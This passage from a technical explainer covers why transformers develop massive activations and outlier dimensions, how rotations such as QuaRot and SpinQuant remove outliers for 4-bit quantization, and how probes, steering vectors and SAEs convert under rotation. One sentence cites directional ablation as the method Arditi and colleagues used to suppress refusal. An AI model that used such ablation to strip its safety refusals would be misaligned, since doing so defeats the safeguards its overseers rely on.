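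### Why massive activations grow so large

Adam's bias toward individual coordinates doesn't explain why the first token's vector becomes so much longer than those of other tokens. Each layer normalizes its input, so the extra length has little effect on the forward computation, but it does shrink the gradients. If a vector is 100 times longer, the same small change to one entry changes its direction about 1/100 as much, so the gradient that passes back through the normalization step is about 100 times smaller.

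This is why Chen and colleagues think massive activations protect earlier layers from the large gradients that attention sinks collect. When token t gives a share aₜ of its attention to the sink, the sink's value vector v receives the same share of the gradient gₜ at that token's attention output:

gradient at v = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the sink 40% of their attention. Any part their gradients share adds up to 400 times its size for one token, while independent noise grows only about 13-fold. The researchers call the result a gradient sink. In their measurements, gradients grew most inside the attention layer on tokens with massive activations, but the gradient in the residual stream usually changed little from one layer to the next.

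They tested the idea with V-scale, the change that suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. It multiplies each value vector by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where each head learns its own C. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so V-scale shrinks both their values and the gradients that flow back through them. If ‖v‖² is C/9, for example, it cuts the gradient to 28% along v and to 10% at right angles to v. In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times to 5.6 times the average of other early tokens.

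V-scale also changes what the model computes, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that applied it only to the gradients, leaving the values unchanged. Massive activations shrank in much the same way. This is strong evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, at least in Llama-like models of this size. It doesn't explain how training arrives at long vectors, since gradient descent doesn't lengthen a vector just because doing so would limit gradients.

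Gated attention combines this effect with a change to the forward computation. It multiplies each entry of a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A head can then switch itself off without a sink, and the gate also weakens the gradients that flow back to the first token. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models with the Pythia-410M design with and without the gate:

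| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| First token's average share of attention | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67.4 |

Kim and colleagues isolated the gate's effect on gradients by keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recalculating the first token's gradient without the gate. This gradient was much larger in every layer. But the gate also removes most of the sink, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in activations is due to gradients. Chen and colleagues' gradient-only control better separates the effect of gradients from that of removing the sink. Alibaba has adopted the gate in its Qwen3-Next model.

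### The life cycle of a massive activation

If long vectors are useful, something must also limit their growth. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by training small models from scratch and examining saved checkpoints of the Pythia models.

Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained with different random seeds, had no coordinate in common among their three largest. Within one run, these coordinates emerge early. The three largest at the end of training were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

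Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits their size. When the researchers continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak without weight decay, the median activation of the sink token kept rising. With weight decay it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. Stronger decay also made massive activations peak earlier and lower, with

peak size ∝ 1 / √λ

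where λ is the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay halves the peak. This follows if the optimizer's push to enlarge an activation of size m is c/m, for some constant c, and weight decay pulls it back with strength λm. The two balance when m² = c/λ. McClendon and colleagues inferred the c/m from the measured peaks, however, so the formula describes their data without independently explaining it.

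Adam also affects how large outliers become. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients on the large coordinates push them to grow at a rate of only about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. Adam's division by √s amplifies these small, steady gradients enough to exceed the decay. On random coordinates, the push toward growth stays near zero even after the division. This suggests how Adam could turn a slight preference for a coordinate into an outlier, but it doesn't explain why some large coordinates later collapse, since their gradients were similar to those of the coordinates that survived.

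The concentration on a few coordinates develops slowly. The three largest coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. Experiments on small, briefly trained models may therefore underestimate how extreme massive activations become in fully trained ones.

McClendon and colleagues also confirmed that the gradient depends on the length of the whole vector. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the product of the sink token's gradient and its root-mean-square activation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. A long vector spread over every coordinate should therefore limit gradients equally well, so the gradient-sink account can explain why the vector is long but not why its length is concentrated in a few coordinates.

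### Separating size from alignment

An identity that He and colleagues used makes the distinction precise. Let x_a be the vector of token a, and let c_i be the list of values that coordinate i takes over all tokens. Then

sum over all pairs of tokens of (x_a · x_b)² = sum over all pairs of coordinates of (c_i · c_j)²

Rotating every vector leaves the left side unchanged. On the right, the terms that pair a coordinate with itself measure that coordinate's size, and the other terms measure how coordinates vary together.

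If two tokens both have the vector (3, 4), the left side is 4 × 25² = 2,500. On the right, the two coordinates contribute 18² and 32², and their overlap contributes 2 × 24². A rotation can turn both vectors into (5, 0). The total is still 2,500, but the first coordinate now supplies all of it.

When a model makes its tokens' vectors similar, whether an outlier coordinate appears depends on the choice of axes. He et al. observed the connection between similarity and outliers in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Adam. The layer with the largest outliers, where kurtosis passed 1,000, also had the most similar vectors, with an average similarity above 0.8.

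Kaul and colleagues came close to testing size and alignment separately. Besides OrthoAdam, they used a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, so that attention weights can sum to less than one and heads don't need a sink. The table shows results for GPT-2 with 130 million parameters.

| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
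| Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

The modified softmax made the first token resemble the others but left the outlier dimensions in place. OrthoAdam left the first token's outliers but removed most of those on other tokens. This supports the paper's view that outlier dimensions and massive activations are separate phenomena, and suggests that outlier dimensions are due mostly to the optimizer and massive activations mostly to the attention sink.

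Something besides Adam and the gain must also be able to align outliers with coordinates. With OrthoAdam alone, the first token's outliers still lay on a few coordinates, although the optimizer had no common axes to favor and the model had a single gain for all coordinates. The results for a small Llama-style model are even harder to explain, because OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis on tokens other than the first (169.5, compared with 170.0 for standard training), yet adding the modified softmax lowered it to 6.9.

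Giving each coordinate its own gain can also bring outliers back. When Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, its kurtosis was 3.0 with a single gain and 381 with separate gains. This suggests that separate gains can be enough to produce outliers, although Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers also form without them.

### Can models do without outliers?

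Kaul and colleagues trained their largest model, a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, both in the standard way and with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. The changes improved perplexity slightly, from 13.4 to 13.3, and reduced the largest activation on the first token, averaged over layers, from 56,798 to 182. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits with a basic method, the standard model's perplexity rose to 3,578, while the modified model's rose only to 13.6.

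In Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, V-scale barely changed average performance on standard benchmarks. It improved accuracy on a task that requires retrieving the right fact from a long text containing several competing ones, but results on harder tasks with a single fact were mixed. With 8-bit activations and one fixed scale per matrix, the ordinary model's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its ability.

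Evidence from longer training runs also suggests that outliers are avoidable. Park and colleagues, cited by McClendon and colleagues, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer and did not get the usual outliers.

The largest models may soon provide better evidence, because Adam is no longer universal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among models trained with Muon, an optimizer that rescales a weight matrix's gradient along its singular directions instead of entry by entry. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers used a version of Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. But developers usually keep Adam for embeddings and other weights that aren't ordinary matrices, so training could still favor single coordinates to some degree.

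There is little evidence so far on how Muon affects outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis after fine-tuning with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks. But kurtosis didn't fully predict which models tolerated 4-bit rounding, and we can't tell from fine-tuning what Muon would do in training from scratch.

*S2D* (2026) concludes that dominant directions carry meaning but that their extreme magnitudes are mostly preventable side effects of AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. This is reasonable for outlier dimensions, but it overstates the optimizer's role in massive activations, because V-scale, gating and extra attention keys all suppress them without changing the optimizer.

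Zeroing outliers severely damages a finished model, but this therefore shows only that the model has come to depend on them. Models trained differently can do the same job, such as switching off attention heads, in other ways. Some outliers may be harder to avoid. He and colleagues found similar kurtosis in the last layers with and without normalization, and they suggest that it comes from the prediction task itself. That would fit the last-layer outliers that raise the scores of common words, since every language model has to account for word frequency.

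### Are there privileged directions off the axes?

Adam makes coordinates special, but training could also give a special role to directions that mix many coordinates. Guda argued for this in an August 2026 blog post about the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*.

Guda takes the activations of many prompts and removes the direction that belongs, in the output table, to the token the model is about to predict. Guda then sorts the directions that are left into bands by how much the activations vary along them between prompts. Band D holds the few directions with the most variation, band S the next few, and band F the remaining thousands.

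The main experiment randomly rotated the activation within one band at every generation step, at about 70% of the model's depth. Across ten models, rotating D changed the first token in 64% of responses. The text first differed after an average of 1.2 tokens when rotating D, 5.6 when rotating S and 22.9 when rotating 12 random dimensions. Rotating D also changed the kind of response in 42% of cases. For example, one model began discussing the task instead of continuing a story.

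These effects are real, but they are weak evidence for a privileged structure around the prediction. Rotating a band with more variation generally moves the activation further, so we would expect the text to change earlier. Guda acknowledges that the random dimensions are an imperfect control.

The role of the predicted token is also uncertain. Its direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variation, which Guda finds striking. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the predicted token's direction is only slightly closer to them than a random one would be. Removing a direction almost at right angles to the main ones barely changes them, so D is probably close to what ordinary principal component analysis would find. Guda did find larger differences between bands in how tightly activations cluster than ordinary principal component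 analysis gave, but hasn't repeated this with the directions of other tokens.

Guda's bands also differ from a privileged basis in the usual sense because they don't form a fixed coordinate system. The starting direction changes with every predicted token, and the bands depend on the choice of prompts. The results show that some off-axis directions affect the output more than others, which the linear representation hypothesis already predicts.

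## How does rotation remove outliers without changing the model's output?

Before rotation, engineers dealt with outliers in two other ways. In one, Dettmers and colleagues kept the coordinates with outliers, about 0.1% of the total, in 16-bit precision and multiplied everything else in 8-bit. This is slower because the hardware has to run two multiplications instead of one.

*SmoothQuant* (2022) instead moves part of the scale from the activations to the weights. It divides activation coordinate j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the weights that read this coordinate by sⱼ, so their product stays the same:

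sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

Here max|Xⱼ| is the coordinate's largest value on sample text, max|Wⱼ| is the largest weight that multiplies it, and α sets how much of the scale moves to the weights. The method works at 8 bits but not at 4, where it raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 83.12. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) gives several reasons. The method moves part of the outliers into the weights, and factors computed from the sample text may not suit new text. When an outlier occurs on only a few tokens, a factor large enough for those tokens shrinks the coordinate to nearly zero on every other token.

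A rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates, whichever coordinate and token it occurs on, and needs no sample text.

### Why the output stays the same

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means that QᵀQ = I, so multiplying by Qᵀ undoes multiplying by Q. Orthogonal matrices preserve length. RMSNorm without its gain only divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, so rotating before this step gives the same result as rotating after it:

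N(Qx) = √d · Qx / ‖Qx‖ = Q · (√d · x / ‖x‖) = Q N(x)

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this to prove that one can rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing its output. They called this property computational invariance. It requires four changes to the weights:

| Weights | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a token | e | Q e |
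| Matrix that reads from the stream | W_in | W_in Qᵀ |
| Matrix that writes to the stream | W_out | Q W_out |
| Output table that scores the next token | U | U Qᵀ |

The proof follows the stream through the model. At the start, the rotated model holds Qe where the original holds e. Now suppose that it holds Qx before some layer. The layer normalizes this to Q N(x) and reads it with W_in Qᵀ. Since W_in Qᵀ Q N(x) = W_in N(x), the layer's neurons or attention heads receive exactly the same numbers as before, and whatever nonlinear computation follows is unchanged. If the original layer would add z to the stream, the rotated one adds Qz, so the stream becomes Qx + Qz = Q(x + z). The same holds for every later layer, and the output table finally undoes the rotation. (A bias that a layer adds to the stream also has to be multiplied by Q.)

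All layers add to the same stream, so they must all use the same Q. Switching to another rotation partway through would require converting the stream during inference.

The RMSNorm gain has to be removed before the rotation, because it multiplies the vector by a diagonal matrix G, and G Q generally differs from Q G. The gain is folded into every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector, replacing W_in with W_in G, and is then set to 1. The last gain, just before the output table, is folded into that table. Models that use one table for both embeddings and output then need two separate tables, because only the output table absorbs the gain.

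### A worked example

In a small example, the stream has two coordinates, currently x = (7, 1), and the layer has a single ReLU neuron. The gain is (0.5, 2), the neuron's input weights are (2, −1), and its output weights are (−2, 1). The rows of the rotation Q are the axes u and v from the first section, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

Folding the gain into the reading weights gives (2 × 0.5, −1 × 2) = (1, −2). Both models below use these folded weights.

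| Step | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (7, 1) | (5, 5) |
| After dividing by the root mean square, 5 | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
| Reading weights | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Neuron's value | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Added to the stream | (−2, 1) | (−0.4, −2.2) |
| New stream | (5, 2) | (4.6, 2.8) |

The neuron has the same value in both models, and rotating the original model's new stream, (5, 2), gives the rotated model's new stream, (4.6, 2.8). In the first row, rotation also turns the uneven vector (7, 1) into (5, 5), which helps with rounding.

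If the gain had stayed in place, the rotated model would have multiplied (1, 1) by it to get (0.5, 2). The unfolded reading weights (2, −1) rotate to (0.4, 2.2), so the neuron's value would have been 0.2 + 4.4 = 4.6 instead of 1.

### Models with other kinds of normalization

LayerNorm's subtraction of the average doesn't commute with a rotation either, so SliceGPT moves it into the weights. It is the same as multiplying by the matrix

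M = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ

where 1 is a vector of ones. Replacing each W_out with M W_out, and subtracting the average from each embedding, ensures that the stream always has an average of zero. LayerNorm then has nothing left to subtract, and it divides by the same number as RMSNorm would. The gain is folded as before. The conversion only reorders the operations, so the model's output stays the same and the rotation can follow.

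In mixture-of-experts models, every expert and the router that chooses among them can absorb the rotation just as an ordinary layer does, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works.

Other designs are harder to rotate. Gemma applies an extra normalization, which includes a gain, to each layer's output. No weight matrix sits between that gain and the stream, so the gain can't be folded into one, and rotating the stream exactly would take an extra matrix multiplication in every layer. Jokar describes a related obstacle in diffusion transformers, which generate images. These models compute their gains during inference, so the gains can't be folded in advance.

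### Which rotation to choose

Computational invariance holds for every orthogonal matrix, including ones that make outliers worse. For example, SliceGPT rotates the residual stream onto its principal components, which concentrates the variance in a few coordinates, and then deletes the coordinates with the least variance. It can remove up to 25% of LLaMA2-70B's parameters and keep 99% of its accuracy.

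Quantization usually works better when variance is spread evenly across coordinates, while classical compression benefits from concentrating it. Jokar attributes the difference to how bits are allocated. Classical methods can give more bits to the coordinates that vary most. The hardware that runs quantized language models uses the same number of bits for every coordinate and makes many coordinates share a scale, so it helps to make the coordinates equally large.

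Hadamard matrices do this well. All their entries have the same magnitude, 1/√d, so each original coordinate contributes equally to every new one. The usual construction starts with a 2 by 2 matrix and doubles it repeatedly:

H₂ = (1/√2) × [1, 1; 1, −1]

H₂ₙ = (1/√2) × [Hₙ, Hₙ; Hₙ, −Hₙ]

The semicolons separate rows. For four coordinates this gives

H₄ = ½ × [1, 1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1]

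Applied to the vector (100, 1, 1, −1), the four rows give

- (100 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 2 = 50.5
- (100 − 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 50.5
- (100 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 50.5
- (100 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 2 = 48.5

The result, (50.5, 50.5, 50.5, 48.5), has the same length as the original, but its largest entry is about half as large. The information in the small entries is still present in the slight differences between the new coordinates, and how well rounding preserves it depends on the step size.

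A fixed Hadamard matrix can also create outliers. For example, H₄ turns (50, 50, 50, 50) into (100, 0, 0, 0). Engineers therefore flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first. If they flip the second one, the vector becomes (50, −50, 50, 50), which H₄ turns into (50, 50, −50, 50). They draw the signs only once, so the combined matrix H · diag(s) is still fixed and orthogonal. It will still concentrate some vectors into a single coordinate, but a model trained independently of the signs is unlikely to produce them. In the worst case, a vector's largest entry is √d times its root mean square, or 64 times for d = 4,096. After a random rotation, this ratio typically grows only like √(log d) and is about 4 for the same d.

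Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix also takes little computation. Because the matrix is built by repeated doubling, a computer needs about d log₂ d additions and subtractions instead of d² multiplications. For 4,096 coordinates, that is about 49,000 operations instead of 16.8 million. Sizes that aren't powers of two need a combination of two matrices. For example, LLaMA2-7B's MLP layers have 11,008 neurons, which is 64 × 172, and Hadamard matrices of both sizes exist.

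### How QuaRot rotates a whole model

Rotating the residual stream doesn't remove outliers that arise inside a layer, such as those in neuron activations. QuaRot, the method of Ashkboos and colleagues, therefore adds rotations at other points. Engineers can fuse some of these into the weights in advance without slowing the model, but the others have to run during inference.

| What QuaRot rotates | What cancels the rotation | When it runs |
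|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The matrices that read from it | Fused in advance |
| Input to the MLP's down-projection | The down-projection matrix | During inference |
| Values within each attention head | The attention output matrix | Fused in advance |
| Attention results across heads | The attention output matrix | During inference |
| Queries and keys, after position encoding | Each other, in the dot product | During inference |

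QuaRot folds the normalization gains into the weights and uses one Hadamard matrix with random signs, Q, to rotate the residual stream throughout the model.

The down-projection's input is the vector of neuron values a, which comes out of a nonlinearity and an entry-by-entry multiplication. Rotating before these operations generally doesn't give the same result as rotating after them, so QuaRot computes Ha during inference, just before rounding. It folds the inverse, Hᵀ, into the down-projection matrix, along with Q because that matrix writes to the rotated stream. W_down then becomes Q W_down Hᵀ.

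**Values and heads.** An attention head only averages value vectors, with weights that are plain numbers. Averaging commutes with a rotation, so QuaRot can replace W_v with H W_v and the head's part of the output matrix, W_o, with W_o Hᵀ:

W_o Hᵀ (p₁ H v₁ + p₂ H v₂ + …) = W_o (p₁ v₁ + p₂ v₂ + …)

This rotation mixes coordinates only within each head. Each head has its own attention weights, so mixing across heads must come after every head has averaged its value vectors. QuaRot applies this cross-head rotation during inference and fuses its inverse into W_o.

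Rotating queries and keys by the same matrix H doesn't change the attention scores, because the scores depend only on dot products and (Hq) · (Hk) = q · k. However, H can't be merged into the query and key weight matrices, because the model applies rotary position embeddings after multiplying by those matrices, and the embeddings don't commute with H. QuaRot therefore rotates both vectors after the position embeddings are applied and stores the rotated keys in the KV cache.

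After adding the rotations, QuaRot rounds the weights with GPTQ, an established method that rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. It also rounds each matrix's input to 4 bits, with one scale per token, and the cached keys and values to 4 bits. The residual stream stays in 16-bit precision.

| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, QuaRot 4-bit | Accuracy, 16-bit (%) | Accuracy, QuaRot 4-bit (%) |
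|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 69.82 | 65.64 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 72.59 | 69.79 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 77.07 | 75.98 |

The 70B model's perplexity rises by 0.47, and it keeps 99% of its average accuracy on six zero-shot tasks. Only this model, the largest, keeps that much of its accuracy, and the 7B model loses more than 4 percentage points. QUIK, an earlier method that keeps 256 outlier coordinates in higher precision, had a perplexity of 6.91 on the 70B model.

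These results depend on GPTQ as well as rotation. With plain rounding of the weights instead, the 7B model's perplexity was 8.37. At 8 bits, plain rounding after rotation was enough, with a perplexity of 5.50.

### Learning a better rotation

All rotations leave the unrounded model's output unchanged, but some suit rounding better than others. H₄ turns the vector (100, 100, 0, 0) into (100, 0, 100, 0), whose largest entry is still 100, and flipping signs first doesn't change that. Another rotation could turn the vector into four entries of about 71.

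Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *SpinQuant* that the choice of rotation affects the quantized model's accuracy. They tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA2-7B, rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits each time. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by 13 points between the best and worst rotations. Random Hadamard matrices did better overall, but their results still differed by up to 6 points.

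SpinQuant therefore learns the rotations. It keeps the model's weights fixed, simulates the rounding, and adjusts the rotations to lower the rounded model's prediction error on sample text. Since the rotations don't change the unrounded model's output, any improvement must come from smaller or less harmful rounding errors.

An ordinary gradient step would produce a matrix that is no longer orthogonal, so SpinQuant updates the rotation R with

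R′ = (I − (α/2) Y)⁻¹ (I + (α/2) Y) R

where α is the step size and Y is a matrix built from the gradient so that Yᵀ = −Y. The product of the first two factors, known as the Cayley transform, is always orthogonal, so R′ is too. With two coordinates it is just a turn by a small angle.

SpinQuant learns only the rotations that it can fuse into the weights, one for the residual stream and one per layer for the values. For the down-projection inputs and for the queries and keys, it uses fixed Hadamard matrices, which are faster to apply during inference. It omits QuaRot's rotation across heads. Learning took 100 steps, which ran in about 30 minutes for LLaMA-3-8B and 3.5 hours for LLaMA2-70B.

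The table shows average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks with weights, activations and KV cache all at 4 bits.

| Model | 16-bit (%) | Random Hadamard rotations (%) | Learned rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 63.9 | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.6 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.0 | 52.4 | 68.6 |

The 16-point gain for Mistral-7B is doubtful. In both settings tested, its score with all four random rotations is identical to its score with just the two learned ones (52.7 in one setting, 52.4 in the other), which suggests a copying error. For the other two models, learning the rotations adds about 2 points.

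When activations have only 4 bits, the rotations that run during inference matter more than learning. LLaMA-3-8B scored 52.6% with only the two fused rotations, which Liu and colleagues had learned. Adding the two that run during inference raised the score to 65.5%. With 8-bit activations and an 8-bit cache, the fused rotations alone reached 68.6%, and the other two added only 0.2 points. Running those two made text generation about 8% slower on a laptop processor.

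Controlling the position of the largest outlier can also improve on a random rotation. In the example (100, 1, 1, −1), all the rotated coordinates are close to 50 because the outlier is in the first position and the first column of H₄ contains only plus signs. If the outlier is in the second position, (1, 100, 1, −1) becomes (50.5, −48.5, 50.5, −50.5). These values form two distant clusters, so most of the quantization levels fall between them and go unused.

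*LightRot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reorders the coordinates so that the largest outlier always lines up with the plus signs, then uses a zero-point to shift the levels toward the single cluster. In the first example, 16 levels between 48.5 and 50.5 are 0.13 apart, compared with 7.2 for 4-bit levels centered on zero. In LLaMA2-7B, reordering narrowed the range of values in the 5% of groups with the worst outliers by a factor of 3.87 on average.

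### Small blocks and 4-bit floating point

QuaRot and SpinQuant spread an outlier over the whole vector, which makes sense when all the coordinates share one scale. Newer number formats give each small block of coordinates its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its block. With these formats, spreading the outlier over the whole vector can increase quantization error.

For example, suppose eight coordinates are split into two blocks of four, (100, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). The outlier forces the first block to use a coarse quantization step, while the second can use a fine one. A full 8 by 8 Hadamard rotation produces eight values between about 33 and 37, so both blocks now need a coarse step. Rotating each block separately lowers the first block's largest value to 50.5 and leaves the second's at 1.

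Researchers had used such block-wise rotations before, partly because they require less computation. Xi, Li and colleagues (2023) typically rotated blocks of 32 coordinates in *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers*.

The two main 4-bit floating-point formats both group numbers into blocks, each with its own scale. Each number is its block's scale multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. These levels are closer together near zero, so a large value in a block causes less rounding error in the small ones than it would with evenly spaced levels.

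| Format | Numbers per block | Scale of each block |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | A power of two |
| NVFP4 | 16 | An 8-bit floating-point number, plus a coarser scale shared by many blocks |

*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) shows that the problem in the eight-coordinate example also occurs in real activations. Before rotation, a small fraction of blocks contained outliers. A full rotation reduced those outliers but substantially increased the largest value in more than 70% of the blocks without outliers, and performance in MXFP4 collapsed. Rotating within each block instead avoided more than 80% of this increase.

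*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) compared rotation sizes on six Llama and Qwen3 models with 4-bit weights and activations. In MXFP4, rotating blocks of 32 raised accuracy by 1.17 percentage points on average. Full rotation helped less but didn't cause a collapse, so the damage from full rotation seems to depend on the model or the rest of the method. Jokar lists the contrast between full and block-wise rotation in MXFP4 as a finding that theory doesn't yet explain.

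In NVFP4, rotating blocks of 32 lowered accuracy by 0.45 points on average, and rotation of any size hurt in eight of nine comparisons. Frumkin and colleagues suggest that NVFP4's smaller blocks and more precise scales already handle most of the variation that a rotation would even out. But the best NVFP4 setup for four of the six models included a rotation. Chance may have played a part, since these were the best of many setups, but the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on any single model.

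Integer formats behave similarly when the groups are small. *GyRot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that full rotation of LLaMA-3-8B clearly helped with large groups. With small groups, it gave little benefit with GPTQ and increased perplexity with plain rounding. As a compromise, the paper recommends rotating 1,024 coordinates at a time but giving every 32 their own scale.

Rotation has mixed effects in training, too. In *TetraJet-v2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 370 million parameters with weights, activations and gradients in NVFP4. Rotating the activations and weights in the forward pass made the models worse, but rotating the inputs to the multiplications that compute gradients made them better.

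### Rotating only the key-value cache

Some systems rotate only what goes into the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself when texts are long. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAW-INT4* on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They rounded the cache to 4-bit integers, with a separate scale for each token and head, and averaged the scores on five reasoning and coding benchmarks.

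| Cache | Average score |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 75.64 |
| 4-bit, no rotation | 0 |
| 4-bit, keys and values rotated in blocks of 16 | 54.83 |
| 4-bit, keys and values rotated in blocks of 64 | 72.29 |
| 4-bit, keys and values rotated in blocks of 128 | 73.11 |
| 4-bit, only keys rotated, in blocks of 128 | 73.78 |

Without rotation, the model produced no meaningful text. Larger blocks work better here because all the coordinates of a head share a scale, unlike in MXFP4. Rotating the values as well didn't help, which fits the earlier finding that keys, but not values, have strong outlier coordinates. Jia and colleagues combined the rotation with the rounding in a single step, so it had no measurable effect on speed.

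A Hadamard matrix may not be enough at lower precision. Jokar reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 69% on five reasoning tasks with OSCAR, a method that rounds the cache to about 2.28 bits, and 10% with an ordinary Hadamard rotation at the same size. OSCAR bases its rotation for the keys on the queries' statistics, because errors in a key affect attention scores only along directions where the queries have nonzero components. At 4 bits, however, Jia and colleagues found that a similar query-based rotation averaged 65.52 on Qwen3-4B, which was worse than the ordinary Hadamard rotation.

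### Which released models use rotation?

Rotation is much more common in research than in released models. Jokar compared the two in mid-2026 and found that most competitive research methods for 4-bit models begin with a rotation or a similar transformation. But the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 don't transform their weights. Their developers instead give each small group of weights its own scale and keep sensitive parts in higher precision, and some also simulate the rounding during training.

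Some developers have released rotated versions of their own models. Meta, for example, published 4-bit SpinQuant versions of its small Llama 3.2 models in 2024. Others have released models that use AWQ, which rescales individual coordinates instead of rotating them. Jokar describes one release with 4-bit activations that rotates the activations at a point where the rotation can't be fused into the weights. Descriptions of models released in NVFP4 don't mention a rotation, which is consistent with Frumkin and colleagues' results.

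Together AI has published the code for SAW-INT4, which it designed to fit how serving systems such as vLLM and SGLang store the cache. This shows that cache rotation is practical, but not how many services use it.

The kind of rotation matters when studying a released model's activations. A fused rotation changes the coordinates of the whole residual stream without adding a visible step to the model, while rotating only the cache leaves the stream in its original coordinates.

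## Which interpretability tools survive an exact rotation?

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs are stored as numbers in a particular coordinate system. When an engineer fuses a rotation into a model's weights, the same numbers represent unrelated directions, so a tool copied over unchanged stops working. Multiplying the tool by the same rotation repairs it exactly. Simple algebra shows which tools still work after rotation alone, though rounding adds its own errors.

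### Converting the tools

Let Q be the rotation of the residual stream, so the rotated model holds Qh wherever the original holds h.

| Tool | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w, b | Qw, b |
| Steering vector | v | Qv |
| Direction to ablate | r | Qr |
| SAE encoder | W_E, b_E | W_E Qᵀ, b_E |
| SAE decoder | W_D, b_D | Q W_D, Q b_D |

A converted probe gives the same score because rotation preserves dot products:

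(Qw) · (Qh) + b = w · h + b

A converted steering vector takes the rotated model to the rotated version of the steered activation:

Qh + αQv = Q(h + αv)

By computational invariance, every later layer then does the same computation as in the original steered model, so both models generate the same text.

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a vector r of length one, which is how Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal. It converts in the same way:

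Qh − (Qr · Qh) Qr = Q(h − (r · h) r)

An SAE reads from the stream and writes in its coordinates just as a layer does, so its two matrices follow the rules for W_in and W_out:

z′ = σ(W_E Qᵀ Q h + b_E) = z

ĥ′ = Q W_D z + Q b_D = Q ĥ

Every dictionary entry is exactly as active as before, so its label still applies. The reconstruction error also keeps its length.

Probes and steering vectors transform the same way under Q only because Q is a rotation. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations instead, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. For example, SmoothQuant divides coordinate j of the activations by sⱼ, so a steering vector's jth entry must also be divided by sⱼ, while a probe's jth weight must be multiplied by it. This illustrates Yao and colleagues' point that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object.

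### Copying a steering vector without converting it

Suppose the original activation is (1, 2, 0, −1), the steering vector is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the rotation is the Hadamard matrix H₄.

| | In original coordinates | In rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 2, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 2, −1) |
| Converted steering vector | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Steered activation | (5, 2, 0, −1) | (3, 2, 4, 1) |
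| Steering vector copied unconverted | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Wrongly steered activation | (3, 4, 2, 1) | (5, 0, 2, −1) |

Adding the unconverted vector to the rotated model has the same effect as adding (2, 2, 2, 2) to the original. The target coordinate moves by only half the intended amount, and the other three also move by 2.

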